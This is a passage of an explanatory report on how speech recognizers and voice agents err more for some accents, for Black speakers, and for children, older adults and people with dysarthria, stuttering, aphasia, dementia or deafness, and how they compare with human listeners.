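Metzger and colleagues tried to measure the trend directly by running the 16 systems on eight sets of recordings that none of the developers had used as a test. Most of the speakers had learned English as a second language. They read aloud material such as sentences from *The Little Prince*, and in one set people described a series of pictures. Another set covered regional accents of Britain and Ireland. For each set, the researchers subtracted the error rate for mainstream US English, or for southern British English in the British and Irish set, from that of the accent with the highest average error rate.

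Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap ran from 9 points, for Irish accents, to 26 points, for Vietnamese accents in the readings from *The Little Prince*. The study looked for a trend using the rank correlation between release date and gap, which would be −1 if every release had a smaller gap than the one before, and 0 if there were no trend.

The gap shrank significantly in two of the eight sets, with a correlation of −0.75 for the British and Irish accents and −0.60 for a set of scripted sentences in which Vietnamese accents were the hardest. In the scripted set, even the system that did best with Vietnamese accents had a gap of 10 points. In the British and Irish set, the gap grew again over the last few releases, and the newest system was back at the average for the whole period.

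The trend is uneven because some later systems do much worse than earlier ones. Meta's MMS, released in 2023 and meant to cover more than a thousand languages, had an error rate 65 points higher than OpenAI's earlier Whisper large-v2 on one set of sentences spoken by people whose first language was Nkore, which is spoken in Uganda. Whisper large-v2 correctly transcribed a Nkore speaker's "draw me a sheep", while NVIDIA's much newer Canary wrote "turn me a say". When a later system did worse than an earlier one on those sentences, the average loss was 14.1 points for Nkore accents and 2.7 points for mainstream US English. The pattern was statistically significant in six of the eight sets. Most developers wouldn't have noticed, because few of their own evaluations took accent into account.

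These "generations" come from different companies with different aims, as Metzger and colleagues acknowledge, so a bank that uses Whisper won't automatically move to MMS a year later. The drops matter to a company that changes supplier or picks a recognizer by its average score. Canary was the top multilingual system on a public leaderboard, with an average error rate of 5%.

The flat trend is uncertain for several reasons. The researchers picked the accent that was worst on average in each set, which made them less likely to pick one that had improved a lot. With only 16 systems, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 in size to be statistically significant, so a slow improvement could go unnoticed. The scripted set has only four speakers per accent, and the picture descriptions include only 22 samples, with one of the researchers supplying the mainstream voice. None of the sets includes AAE.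 Nearly all the systems were open models, and the main commercial one was Google's Chirp 3.

Still, the finding counts against the idea that scale will close the gap automatically. If bigger models and more training speech reliably helped the worst-served accents, that should be visible in more than two of the eight sets.

### Black and white speakers reading the same sentences

Those recordings don't include AAE, but Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) covered Black speakers in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* They tested nine open models on about 43,000 recordings. Their ethnicity data came from Fair-Speech, a Meta collection in which people in the United States all read the same prompts.

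The study focused on the decoder, the part of a recognizer that writes out the text. Wav2Vec2 has no language model and turns sound directly into letters. Whisper's decoder learned which words tend to follow others from 680,000 hours of transcribed speech. Newer systems send the audio to a language model already trained on huge amounts of text, mostly standard written English. There was reason to worry that such a decoder would push everyone's words toward the standard and widen the racial gap.

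| Model | Language model | Black speakers' WER | White speakers' WER | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | none | 41.6% | 26.3% | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| Whisper-small | learned from transcripts | 18.6% | 10.5% | 8.1 | 1.8 |
| Whisper-medium | learned from transcripts | 12.4% | 9.8% | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | learned from transcripts | 10.2% | 9.4% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
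| Granite-2B | pretrained on text | 13.4% | 10.0% | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Granite-8B | pretrained on text | 12.1% | 7.6% | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Canary-Qwen | pretrained on text | 11.7% | 4.9% | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | pretrained on text | 11.0% | 3.0% | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | pretrained on text | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 | 3.0 |

Black speakers had the highest error rate of seven ethnic groups with every model. Ginjala and colleagues nevertheless conclude that pretrained language models don't amplify racial bias. They divide the worst group's error rate by the best group's, which gives ratios of 2.3 to 3.7 for the five models with pretrained language models and 3.1 to 4.0 for the three Whisper models. With Whisper, Asian speakers have the lowest error rate. If one compares only Black and white speakers, as the table does, all five models with pretrained language models have larger gaps than the two larger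 Whisper models.

There is still a good case that the language model doesn't cause the gap. Wav2Vec2 has no language model and has the largest gap in points. The five models with pretrained language models have ratios from 1.3 to 3.7, so something else must matter, such as the training recordings or the part that processes the audio. And everyone in Fair-Speech read the same sentences, so a decoder that favors standard English should help them all.

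But the last point is also a weakness of the test. The worry was that a language model would mishandle AAE grammar, such as "he a pastor." These recordings contain almost none of it, because people reading a prompt aloud don't use that grammar unless the prompt does. Results might differ in a test on conversation.

Qwen3-1.7B has the lowest error rate for Black speakers of any model in the table, 8.45% before rounding, but that is three times its rate for white speakers. Whisper-large-v3 has nearly equal rates for the two groups, but it would misunderstand Black customers more often. Its rates are close partly because it does badly with white speakers, whose error rate was nearly three times that of Asian speakers reading the same sentences. A restaurant that wanted the fewest mistakes for Black customers would do best with Qwen3-1.7B, but those customers would get a much larger share of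 the remaining mistakes.

### Why Whisper invents words for some accents

Ginjala and colleagues measured accent gaps using Common Voice, a collection in which volunteers read sentences aloud and describe their own accents. Whisper-large-v3 got 19.0% of words wrong for speakers with Indian accents and 7.5% for speakers with US accents. The smaller Whisper-medium got 13.2% wrong for speakers with Indian accents.

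Whisper's larger models substituted wrong words less often, at 12.9% for small, 10.0% for medium and 8.3% for large-v3. Extra words fell from 3.2% with small to 1.5% with medium, but rose to 9.6% with large-v3, and about half of that model's errors on Indian-accented speech were words nobody had said. One speaker read "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", and the transcript had "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". Another speaker's sentence was about a man named Boyd, and the model produced "the 1st day of the 1st day of the 1st day of".

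Whisper's decoder writes a transcript one piece at a time, choosing each piece based on the audio and the text it has already written. When little of its training data resembles the audio, the earlier text has more influence, and the decoder can produce a fluent sentence that fits that text but not the audio. Repetition is a particular risk because a phrase that has already appeared twice is likely to be chosen again.

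Ginjala and colleagues tested this account by silencing 30% of each recording in scattered chunks. Whisper-small then inserted 51,797 words across the Fair-Speech recordings, 86% of them in repetitive loops. Wav2Vec2, which has no language model, hardly looped. Qwen3-1.7B, which has a pretrained language model, inserted 1,353 words and also rarely looped, so having a language model isn't enough to cause loops. The researchers suspect that looping depends on how much detail survives when a model compresses the audio. Granite, which compresses heavily, looped much more than Qwen, which compresses little. Granite-2B also had a bigger spread between accents than the Qwen model of similar size, but a smaller one between ethnic groups. The compression explanation is reasonable, but the companies trained these models on different speech, which could also account for the differences.

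The 19% figure is too uncertain to quote without its margin of error, which runs from 9.5% to 43.5%. The sample has 511 Indian-accented recordings, and a handful of runaway transcripts can change the average substantially. *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same Whisper model on about ten hours of Indian English from YouTube and found an error rate of 7.9%. Most Indian-accented callers might have no trouble, while a few would get transcripts containing nothing they said.

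Moderate background noise widened the accent gap, raising Qwen3-1.7B's error rate from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents and from 5.8% to 7.4% for US accents. A drive-thru is often noisier than a volunteer's home, so the gap between accents there may be wider than in these tests. But when the researchers degraded the audio severely by silencing 30% of each recording, the ratio between ethnic groups' error rates shrank for every model, because the rates rose so much for everybody.

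### Which claims about progress hold up

The 2020 audit and the newest results don't show a trend when compared, because the 2020 figures come from people talking in interviews and the later ones from people reading prompts. Black speakers' error rate was 35% in the audit and 8.5% in the newest results, while white speakers' was 19% and 2.8%. The gap is about ten points smaller in the newer results, but the ratio is three instead of under two. The choice of recordings can determine whether a gap appears at all. Qwen3-1.7B had the same error rate for men and women on Common Voice, 8.0%, but on Fair-Speech it got 6.8% of men's words wrong and 3.1% of women's.

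Comparisons on the same recordings support the vendors' claim that errors are falling, at least for Black speakers. On Fair-Speech, the error rate for Black speakers fell from 18.6% with Whisper-small to 10.2% with Whisper-large-v3 and 8.5% with Qwen3-1.7B. The claim is less secure for accents, because later systems sometimes did much worse, as the Nkore speakers' results show.

The evidence that the gap itself is closing is much weaker. Within the Whisper family, the gap between Black and white speakers closed almost entirely as the models grew, both in percentage points and as a ratio. But from Whisper-large-v3 to Qwen3-1.7B, a newer model from another developer, error rates fell by 6.6 points for white speakers and only 1.8 for Black speakers, and the gap reopened on both measures. For accents, Metzger and colleagues found that the gap in points shrank in two of eight sets. They didn't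 look for a trend in ratios, which would probably be worse because many systems now make almost no errors on mainstream US English in these tests. If a system gets 2% of words wrong for mainstream speakers and has a 10-point gap, speakers with the other accent get six times as many errors.

Commercial systems are harder to judge. The two audits that compared Black and white speakers on them date from 2019 and 2022. The companies don't disclose whether their voice assistants use the same software as the services Stanford's researchers tested. Drive-thru vendors say they build their recognizers for noise and regional accents, but none of these studies tested one. A vendor could show whether its system has an error gap by running it on recordings like those in the studies and publishing the results for each group.

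The most recent scores for commercial services come from Tu and colleagues, who tested 15 systems on spontaneous speech in six English accents. They included no mainstream accent for comparison, so their results can't show a gap, but error rates did differ widely between suppliers. On Indian English, Google's Chirp 3 had an error rate of 8.1% and Microsoft's Azure 33.0%. Scottish English was the hardest accent for 12 of the 15 systems, and the best of them still got 23.7% of the words wrong, so high error rates aren't limited to people who learned English as a second language.

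## Error gaps by age and disability

Age and disability can change the speed, loudness and steadiness of a voice, or put a long silence in the middle of a request. A customer with a Scottish accent may pronounce words in ways that were rare in a recognizer's training data, but usually speaks at an ordinary pace and volume, without long pauses. Collecting recordings of every accent would therefore probably not fix the errors linked to age and disability. Some of these error rates are also much higher than those for accents. Commercial services tested in late 2025 got more than half the words wrong for people with severe speech impairments.

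In *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026) tested nine recent systems from Google, Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, and three of their own models, on Dutch speech. For most of these systems, severe motor impairment and limited proficiency in Dutch affected recognition more than demographic or social differences did. The researchers infer that ordinary training recordings already contain enough demographic variety. They also found that a company's updates don't always narrow the gaps between groups.

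### Children and older adults

That conclusion doesn't fit children well, at least in English. Their voices are higher than adults', their vocal tracts are still growing, and their rhythm and pronunciation are less steady. Older people may speak more quietly and slowly, with a hoarse, breathy or trembling voice. Tay and colleagues tested seven systems on WildASR, a collection of real recordings they built that includes both groups. Tu and colleagues tested 14 systems on about ten hours of English speech from each group, taken from YouTube.

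| Test | Children's WER, best to worst system | Older adults' WER, best to worst system |
|---|---|---|
| Tay and colleagues | 18.2% to 29.4% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| Tu and colleagues | 17.9% to 45.2% | 13.5% to 36.9% |

In both tests, the best system got nearly one word in five wrong on children's speech, and Whisper large-v3 had error rates of 21.7% and 21.2%. Many children order at drive-thrus, though few phone a bank. People who transcribed WildASR samples had an average error rate of 4.7%, so the recordings are mostly intelligible.

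The results for older adults conflict, probably because the recordings differed. WildASR's speakers were 50 or over, a low cutoff for a study of aging voices. Tay and colleagues chose clips in which age was the main influence on the voice, but Whisper still got only one word in 500 wrong. Tu and colleagues used unscripted conversation, often with background noise. On the same kind of YouTube audio, the best systems got 7.0% of words wrong for Indian English and 23.7% for Scottish English, so the 13.5% for older adults may come from the setting as much as from age. Neither test included younger adults recorded in the same way, so neither can be used to measure an error gap between age groups.

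Low English error rates for older people don't carry over to other languages. In Mandarin, the seven systems WildASR tested got between 18.6% and 52.6% of characters wrong for older speakers.

### Dysarthria

Dysarthria is slurred or imprecise speech caused by weak or poorly coordinated muscles. Its causes include cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, strokes and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Consonants blur, vowels shift, and speed and stress vary, so the sound may fit several words equally well. Parkinson's disease also often makes speech quiet, flat and breathy.

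*Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services over two days in September 2025, using 732 utterances from eight people with cerebral palsy or ALS.

| Severity | Speakers | Best service's WER | Worst service's WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7% | 31.6% |
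| Severe | 4 | 51.8% | 68.8% |

With so few speakers, the table gives only a rough idea of each severity level. In the severe group, one speaker had an average error rate of 49% across the eight services and another had 78%. The speakers also wore head-mounted microphones, which favored the software. The researchers left out anything shorter than three words, such as "yes", "no" and "stop", the words a voice agent relies on when it asks a customer to confirm an order.

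Four of the eight services use general language models. These did no better than ordinary recognizers on severe dysarthria, although such models might be able to work out an unclear word from its context. OpenAI's GPT-4o sometimes transcribed speech into another language. Telling it to transcribe word for word in English cut its error rate for severely dysarthric speech from 60% to 53%. The two Deepgram services sometimes returned nothing, which may be less harmful because an agent can detect an empty transcript and ask again.

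### Stuttering

People who stutter generally know which word they want. *STEAMROLLER* (2026), a paper on speech recognition systems for them, lists five forms of stuttering: blocks (where speech stops), stretched sounds, repeated sounds, repeated words or phrases, and interjections such as "um". To get an order right, software has to work out which sounds to leave out.

A stuttered sentence has two correct transcripts, one of the intended words and one of every sound the person made. A voice agent needs the first, while a speech therapist may need the second. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) scored 11 open models against both, using 3,430 clips from interviews with people who stutter. NVIDIA's Canary had the lowest error rate on the intended words, at 13.9%, followed by Whisper large-v3 at 16.1%. Another NVIDIA model was best at writing down every repetition but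 had an error rate of 27.4% on the intended words.

The design of the models probably explains the reversal, since NVIDIA trained its models on mostly the same speech. Canary and Whisper predict each word partly from the words before it, which helps them leave out repetitions. The other model relies more on the sound at each moment, so it transcribes the repetitions.

Stretched sounds caused the fewest errors. Part-syllables and repetitions of several syllables caused the most, because the models transcribed the fragments as words. When one speaker said "I had therapy" with several false starts, Canary transcribed it as "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat." Even a perfect transcript may not be enough to get a restaurant order right, since "a taco, a taco" could mean one taco or two.

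The study had no fluent speakers for comparison, so it shows how often the models fail but not how large the gap is.

### Aphasia and how to audit for it

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage. The speech muscles may work normally, but words come late, in fragments, or wrong. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (2026), Mei, Choi and colleagues tested services from Amazon, AssemblyAI, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Rev AI on interviews with 321 people with aphasia and 216 people without it. One of the researchers, Allison Koenecke, also led the 2020 audit of Black and white speakers.

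All six services had error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for the speakers with aphasia. Rev AI had the lowest rates, at 12% with aphasia and 6% without, and Microsoft had the highest, at 17% and 9%. When the researchers controlled for differences such as age, race, education and background noise, aphasia still added about 7 points to the error rate.

Mei and colleagues name three common pitfalls in speech recognition audits: auditors clean up the text in only one way, treat everyone in a group as alike, and use word error rate as their only measure.

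Before counting errors, an auditor usually lowercases the text, removes punctuation and often deletes fillers and repetitions. One speaker began a sentence with "H- h- he he wanted to", which can reasonably become "he he wanted to" or "he wanted to". Whisper made fewer errors than Amazon when the researchers cleaned the text lightly, but more when they cleaned it heavily. When they asked people with aphasia which version they would want, all six who answered chose the most heavily cleaned one as closest to what they had meant to say. A voice agent also needs that version. Average error rates for people with aphasia stayed within 2 points of each other whichever method the researchers used, so the choice mattered less for measuring the size of the problem.

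Dividing speakers by type of aphasia changed the picture much more.

| Type of aphasia | Speakers | Average WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 216 | 7% |
| Anomic (mild trouble finding words) | 98 | 11.7% |
| Conduction (trouble repeating words) | 32 | 15.9% |
| Wernicke's (fluent, with many wrong words) | 19 | 17.8% |
| Broca's (short, effortful phrases) | 89 | 21.5% |
| Global (the most severe) | 12 | 30.5% |

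Whisper ranked third of the six services for anomic aphasia, a mild type, and last for global aphasia, the most severe. The ranking for global aphasia is uncertain because it is based on 12 speakers, but if it holds, a bank that chose Whisper for its results with mild cases would have picked the worst service for the callers with the greatest difficulty.

The researchers collected all the transcripts in October 2023, and the companies have released newer systems since, so the exact gaps are out of date. The criticisms of method apply just as well to audits of newer systems.

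### Words nobody said

Aphasia often causes long pauses, and a pause can make a speech recognizer invent words. With no speech to transcribe, the decoder may continue from the text it has already produced. The same weakness leads Whisper to invent words for some Indian-accented speakers.

Koenecke and others, including some of the aphasia audit's researchers, described the problem in *Careless Whisper* (2024). In one example, a person talked about having been ill with a viral infection, and Whisper added that the person had taken "Hyperactivated Antibiotics", which nobody had mentioned.

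Mei and colleagues found 56 hallucinations of this kind in Whisper's transcripts and none in those of the other five services. People with aphasia were speaking in 53 of the 56 cases. They supplied about 70% of the clips, so an even spread would have given them about 39. The researchers checked only some of the transcripts by hand, so the true total is probably higher. Hallucinations were more likely in clips with a larger share of silence. After making small edits to some recordings, such as adding seconds of silence at the end, the researchers found 85 hallucinations for speakers with aphasia and 65 for the others.

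Whisper hallucinates in 0.9% of clips, which barely affects its average word error rate. But customers can't easily guard against hallucinations, because an invented item has no connection to anything they said. A misheard word usually resembles the real one, so the customer may recognize what went wrong.

Later systems still do badly when speech stops and starts. Tay and colleagues inserted three to five bursts of steady noise, each less than half a second long, between stretches of speech. They tested seven systems, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which is much newer than the models in the aphasia audit. On English conversation, the average error rate rose from 19.9% to 87.6%. In Japanese and Korean, it went above 100%. On English sentences read aloud, it rose only from 4.1% to 6.7%. A pause at a drive-thru is more like the conversation test, because the customer is talking freely and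 the engine keeps running.

Hallucination isn't inevitable, though. Ginjala and colleagues tested models by silencing parts of recordings, and Qwen's rarely fell into repetitive loops. A buyer could run the same kind of test before choosing a recognizer.

### Cutting in on slow speakers

A voice agent has to decide when to reply, unlike software that transcribes a finished recording. *FireRedChat* (2025), a paper describing one such agent, notes that speech has no equivalent of pressing "send" on a typed message.

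The simplest way for a voice agent to decide that a customer has finished speaking is to wait for a set length of silence. Suppose an agent replies after 0.8 seconds, and a customer with aphasia needs two seconds to get from "a burrito with" to "beans". The agent cuts in after "with", and the recognizer may fill in the rest. Waiting 2.5 seconds would give this customer time to finish, but it would add 1.7 seconds to each exchange for every customer, or 17 seconds to an order with ten exchanges. Restaurants that compete on speed have a reason to keep the wait short, even though slow speakers are then more likely to be interrupted and have their orders misheard.

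In the aphasia audit, Microsoft's default setting stopped transcribing during long pauses, so Mei and colleagues switched to one that kept going. With the same speakers, a company using the default would therefore probably have seen an error rate above the 17% reported for Microsoft. Voice systems also commonly cut off people who stutter, according to *Stuttering-Aware Automatic Speech Recognition for Indonesian Language* (2026).

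There are better ways than a timer to tell when a speaker has finished. *TurnBench* (2026), which tested software for this task, found that detectors relying on sound alone too often responded before the speaker had finished. Detectors that also considered the words stayed within the test's limit on these false alarms. OpenAI offers both kinds, and their false-alarm rates differed sharply even though the two modes were otherwise identical. So some companies could interrupt fewer customers by changing a setting.

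Software that detects when someone is about to finish speaking may help slow speakers less than others. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026), a study of Turkish, lists the signs: a complete sentence, a change in intonation, a drawn-out last syllable, a drop in loudness, and a glance at the listener. Disability can alter most of these. Parkinson's disease flattens intonation, people with dementia may draw out many syllables, and people with aphasia may never produce a complete sentence. Over a speaker post or a phone line, the software can't see a glance.

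### Dementia, deafness and short commands

Ordering food resembles giving commands to Amazon's Alexa more than it resembles an interview, and two 2026 studies used such commands. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 83 older adults reading 29 commands aloud, such as a request to turn on the bedroom light. Thirty had normal cognition, 25 had dementia, and 28 had mild cognitive impairment, a decline that often comes before dementia.

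The researchers ran the recordings through two small versions of Whisper. They estimated that dementia raised the error rate by about 14 percentage points, while mild impairment made no detectable difference. The gap was smaller with the larger model. People with dementia spoke more slowly and quietly, and transcripts of quiet or unsteady voices contained more errors.

The true gap may be wider because the study excluded people with severe impairment, some of whom couldn't read the commands in full. Participants also read the commands aloud, which is easier than working out what to say. Surprisingly, the group with dementia paused for a smaller share of the time than the others, which might not be true in conversation. Cohn and colleagues also dropped a command to call a phone number because it produced many errors for everybody, but phone lines for banks and benefits offices depend on callers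 reading out numbers.

Many voice assistants also give users a fixed time to reply, which can cut off people with dementia before they finish. Larger models won't fix this because the time limit is separate from transcription accuracy.

People who have been deaf from an early age may speak with unusual rhythm, pitch and articulation because they can't monitor their voices by ear. *EvolveCaptions* (2025), a paper on captioning for deaf users, says that most commercial speech recognizers were trained on fluent speakers without disabilities. For *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026), DeVries, Okosi and colleagues asked 20 deaf and hard-of-hearing people to carry out ten tasks by speaking to an Alexa device. Half of them had no recognition errors, and another quarter had error rates under 10%. One participant, who had avoided such devices for years, was "impressed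 with how much the device understood me". But Alexa didn't register the voices of two participants at all.

DeVries and colleagues think the narrow range of commands helped, because Alexa could match an unclear phrase to one of a few plausible requests. A restaurant menu might help in the same way. There is less reason for optimism about open-ended calls. The researchers note that general transcription still struggles with deaf speech.

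The Alexa device also showed captions of its replies. A drive-thru speaker or a phone call may provide only a voice, so a deaf customer may not be able to follow the agent's questions or check what it reads back, even if it gets the order right. Word error rate doesn't capture this problem because it measures only how accurately the system recognizes the customer's speech.

### What more recordings can do

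Researchers attribute many of these gaps to a shortage of data. The best evidence that more recordings help comes from the Speech Accessibility Project, a University of Illinois effort to collect English speech from people with disabilities. Its 2025 competition released about 415 hours of speech from 524 people with Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome, ALS, cerebral palsy or the effects of a stroke. Before that, the largest comparable English collection had 22 hours from 16 people.

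*The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) reports that an unmodified Whisper large-v2 got 17.8% of the test words wrong. The newer Whisper large-v3 did worse, at 22.8%. The winning team reached 8.1% by further training an existing NVIDIA model on the project's recordings.

The organizers scored every system generously, comparing each transcript with two versions of the sentence, one with the stumbles and one without, and counting whichever gave fewer errors. The test also had no speakers without disabilities, so it doesn't show how much of the gap remains. Zheng and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2008 and 2023 the lowest error rates fell to a third of their earlier level for people with dysarthria and to a fifth for people without it, which means the ratio between the two groups' error rates grew.

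Still, the improvement is useful for restaurants and call centers because the test speakers were not in the training data. Other researchers adapt a model to one person's voice, which can greatly reduce errors on dysarthric and accented speech, according to Project Euphonia results cited in *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026). A bank might be able to do this for a regular customer who agreed to it, but a drive-thru doesn't know who is ordering and can't ask each customer to record practice phrases first.

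The gains may also extend beyond the people in the collection. Rachid Riad, whose company Callyope took part, told the Speech Accessibility Project (2025) that its recordings had improved his team's results in several languages and for other conditions. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted a second competition as one of 16 for 2026 (Speech Accessibility Project, 2026). Its training set is larger, with recordings from 1,157 people in the *SAPC2* release. The project has also supplied recordings for measuring delay. The first competition didn't score delay, but a voice agent needs a recognizer that is fast as well as accurate.

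### Who is missing from the data

The project at first recruited only people with Parkinson's disease, so they dominate the early collection. They supplied about three quarters of the speech in the 2025 test. Zheng and colleagues could give separate results for Parkinson's disease and for ALS. The unmodified Whisper got about 17% of words wrong for each group, while the top five systems averaged 10.1% for Parkinson's disease and 7.4% for ALS, so accuracy improved less for the group that supplied most of the speech. The test had too few speakers with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or a history of stroke for the same analysis. An average error rate of 8.1% is therefore little help in judging whether a system would understand a caller with Down syndrome.

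Nearly every study includes few people with severe impairments. The aphasia audit had 12 speakers with global aphasia, the commercial dysarthria test had four speakers with severe dysarthria, and the dementia study left out the most impaired people. Herron and colleagues recommend about 35 speakers to detect a 10-point gap, and none of these groups is that large.

Data on combinations of traits is even scarcer. Five of the 25 people with dementia were Black. In the aphasia audit, Black speakers had error rates about 5 percentage points higher than white speakers after the researchers adjusted for aphasia and other differences. No study here has enough speakers to show how well a recognizer works for someone who speaks African American English and has had a stroke.

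The data also cover few languages. The Speech Accessibility Project collects only English speech from the United States, Canada and Puerto Rico. WildASR covers four languages, but Tay and colleagues found enough good recordings of children and older people in only two, English and Chinese.

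## Whether a human worker would have understood better

A voice agent's error gap leaves customers worse off than before only if the employee it replaced had a smaller one. According to recent evidence, the best speech recognizers now transcribe some kinds of difficult speech about as well as people do. But employees do more than transcribe, and they don't all make the same mistakes.

### People and software on the same recordings

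People used to be far better than software at transcription. In *Human benchmarks for speaker independent large vocabulary recognition performance* (van Leeuwen, van den Berg and Steeneken, 1995), thirty listeners got 2.6% of the words wrong in 80 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, while three speech recognizers got 12.6% wrong on the same sentences.

Two decades later, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) reported that Microsoft's software had matched professional transcribers on phone conversations. To measure people doing their normal work, the researchers slipped the test recordings into a commercial transcription firm's weekly workload. One transcriber wrote each text and another corrected it. Both heard the same short fragments as the software, from one side of the call, so they had little context for working out an unclear word.

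*Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech* (Huisman, Popa and colleagues, 2026) compared software with native Dutch listeners on the speech of Dutch children, older adults, and speakers of Flemish, the Dutch of northern Belgium. Software tends to serve these groups badly. Google Telephony, a recognizer designed for phone calls, did best of the systems and roughly matched the listeners, and software beat them in some cases. The researchers call these results preliminary and warn that the choice of test clips influenced the comparison.

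*Comparing Human Listeners and Dutch ASR on Transcribing Child Speech* (Huisman, 2026), a student project in the same laboratory at Delft University of Technology, had 20 adults each transcribe 40 clips of children aged 7 to 11 talking to a machine. The adults got 17.6% of words wrong, Google's software 12.8%, and a model trained by the Delft researchers 18.5%. None of these differences was statistically significant. With so few clips, one child can also shift the result. The two sentences that listeners found hardest, in which they got 81% and 56% of the words wrong, came from the same nine-year-old.

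Some of the errors were only spelling differences. One child said "me vader me broer en me moeder", meaning "my father, my brother and my mother". A listener who typed "mijn", the standard Dutch word for "my", all three times was marked down for three errors in seven words despite understanding the child perfectly. In *Human vs AI*, a test on teenagers, Singh (2026) found that ignoring such differences lowered error rates considerably.

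In *How good are humans at recognizing Flemish speech*, Popa let people hear each of 40 clips twice, and the software still made fewer errors. A weakness of the test is that the listeners were Dutch, while a restaurant in Flanders would mostly hire Flemish staff.

Human listeners can also understand some groups of speakers better than others. In *Human vs AI*, Weng compared listeners with software on 40 clips of Dutch speakers aged 65 and over and found that they did about equally well overall. The listeners' accuracy varied significantly with the speaker's age and region, while the software's didn't. This is some evidence against assuming that people understand different speakers more evenly than software does, though 40 clips are too few to show that the software had no gap.

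*Comparing Human and Automatic Recognition of Dutch Dysarthric Continuous Speech* (Zhang, de Groot and colleagues, 2026) tested human listeners and three off-the-shelf recognizers, including Whisper large-v3 and Google's Chirp 3, on recordings of one person with severe dysarthria. The listeners and all three recognizers got more than 70% of words wrong on average. After further training on this person's voice, the models beat the listeners, but their error rate was still above 23%. One speaker can't represent everyone with dysarthria, and a relative or regular carer might do much better than a stranger, just as the retrained models did better than the off-the-shelf ones.

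People don't clearly understand speech better than machines in noise either. Eleanor Chodroff and Chloe Patman tested speech recognizers against British listeners, using pub noise and speakers wearing cotton face masks. OpenAI's latest system did better than the listeners, with one exception, according to the University of Zurich.

People had an advantage with single words. In *Accented sentence and word recognition*, 75 people and several sizes of the speech recognition model Whisper transcribed the last word of 300 English sentences, half of them spoken with a Mexican Spanish accent. Whisper made more errors with the Spanish accent than with the US one. When the researchers cut out the last words and played them alone, people were more accurate than Whisper. Customers at a drive-through speaker often answer in one word, such as "large" or "no".

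The Dutch tests of children and older adults included no recordings of ordinary adults, so they can't show whether the error gap between these groups is larger for human listeners or for software. If both make the same number of errors on difficult speech, whichever makes fewer on easy speech has the larger gap, and that could be the human listeners.

### Dialect and accent bias in human listeners

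Even professional listeners can do badly with an unfamiliar dialect. *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019) tested 27 Philadelphia court reporters, a third of the city's official pool. These reporters need certification at 95% or 98% accuracy, and their transcripts become the official record. Nine speakers of African American English (AAE) recorded 83 sentences containing features of its grammar. The reporters heard each sentence twice at high volume and then had ten seconds to finish writing.

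The reporters got 82.9% of the words right and 59.5% of the sentences entirely right. In 31% of the sentences, their errors changed the who, what, when or where. One reporter wrote "He's bindling me" for "He don't eat meat". The reporters correctly paraphrased at most a third of the sentences. In their own account, also titled *Testifying While Black*, Jones and Kalbfeld report that Black reporters did no better overall than white ones, and that many reporters assumed from the voices that the speakers were criminals.

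The study had no mainstream sentences for comparison, so it could judge the reporters only against their certification standard, which is based mainly on the speech of lawyers and judges. The test sentences also contained more AAE grammar than a typical food order. The reporters' word error rate of 17% falls between the 8.5% and 35% that software has shown with Black speakers, but the recordings were too different to rank people against machines. Still, the results weaken any argument that assumes people understand AAE well.

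A bank clerk also has to decide whether to believe a caller. In *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, listeners judged trivia such as "Ants don't sleep" to be less true when they heard it in a foreign accent. The researchers attributed this to the effort of understanding the accent rather than to prejudice, because the speakers were only repeating statements that a native speaker had supplied. Listeners who knew about the effect corrected for it when the accent was mild, but not when it was heavy.

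Later results are mixed. In Popular Science's *Why people trust accents that match their own, even when they shouldn’t*, researchers reported the same effect for Polish accents. A close replication, *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments* (2024), found that the accent affected neither understanding nor belief. FORRT's online record of replications lists it as a failed replication in the entry *Exposing Individuals to Foreign Accent Increases their Trust*. The replication's researchers say their result is compatible with the original explanation. That is reasonable, since listeners who follow an accent easily make no extra effort that could count against the speaker. The bias may therefore appear only when an accent is hard to follow, and it would matter more in a bank payment dispute than at a drive-thru.

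### What a transcription test leaves out

Huisman let listeners hear each clip only once, reasoning that nobody can replay a conversation, but a cashier can ask, "Sorry, was that no sour cream?" and hear the doubtful word again. In Huisman's pilot, one person's error rate fell from 20.4% with a single hearing to 13.7% with up to three, which gives a rough idea of how much repetition helps. Some of the improvement may have come from remembering the clips, since that person had just done the whole test.

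A worker has to notice that something is unclear before asking a question like the cashier's. In the children's test, people left out many more words than the software did, probably because they wrote nothing when they weren't sure, while most recognizers write down their best guess. WER counts a missing word and a wrong word equally, but at a speaker post a missing word is better because it leads to a question, while a wrong guess can go straight into the order.

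Employees can also use the setting to work out what a customer said. A cashier may see a child pointing at a picture on the menu, or recall that the last three drivers asked for the same promotion. Popa found that people's wrong guesses tended to fit the context, while the software produced more unrelated words.

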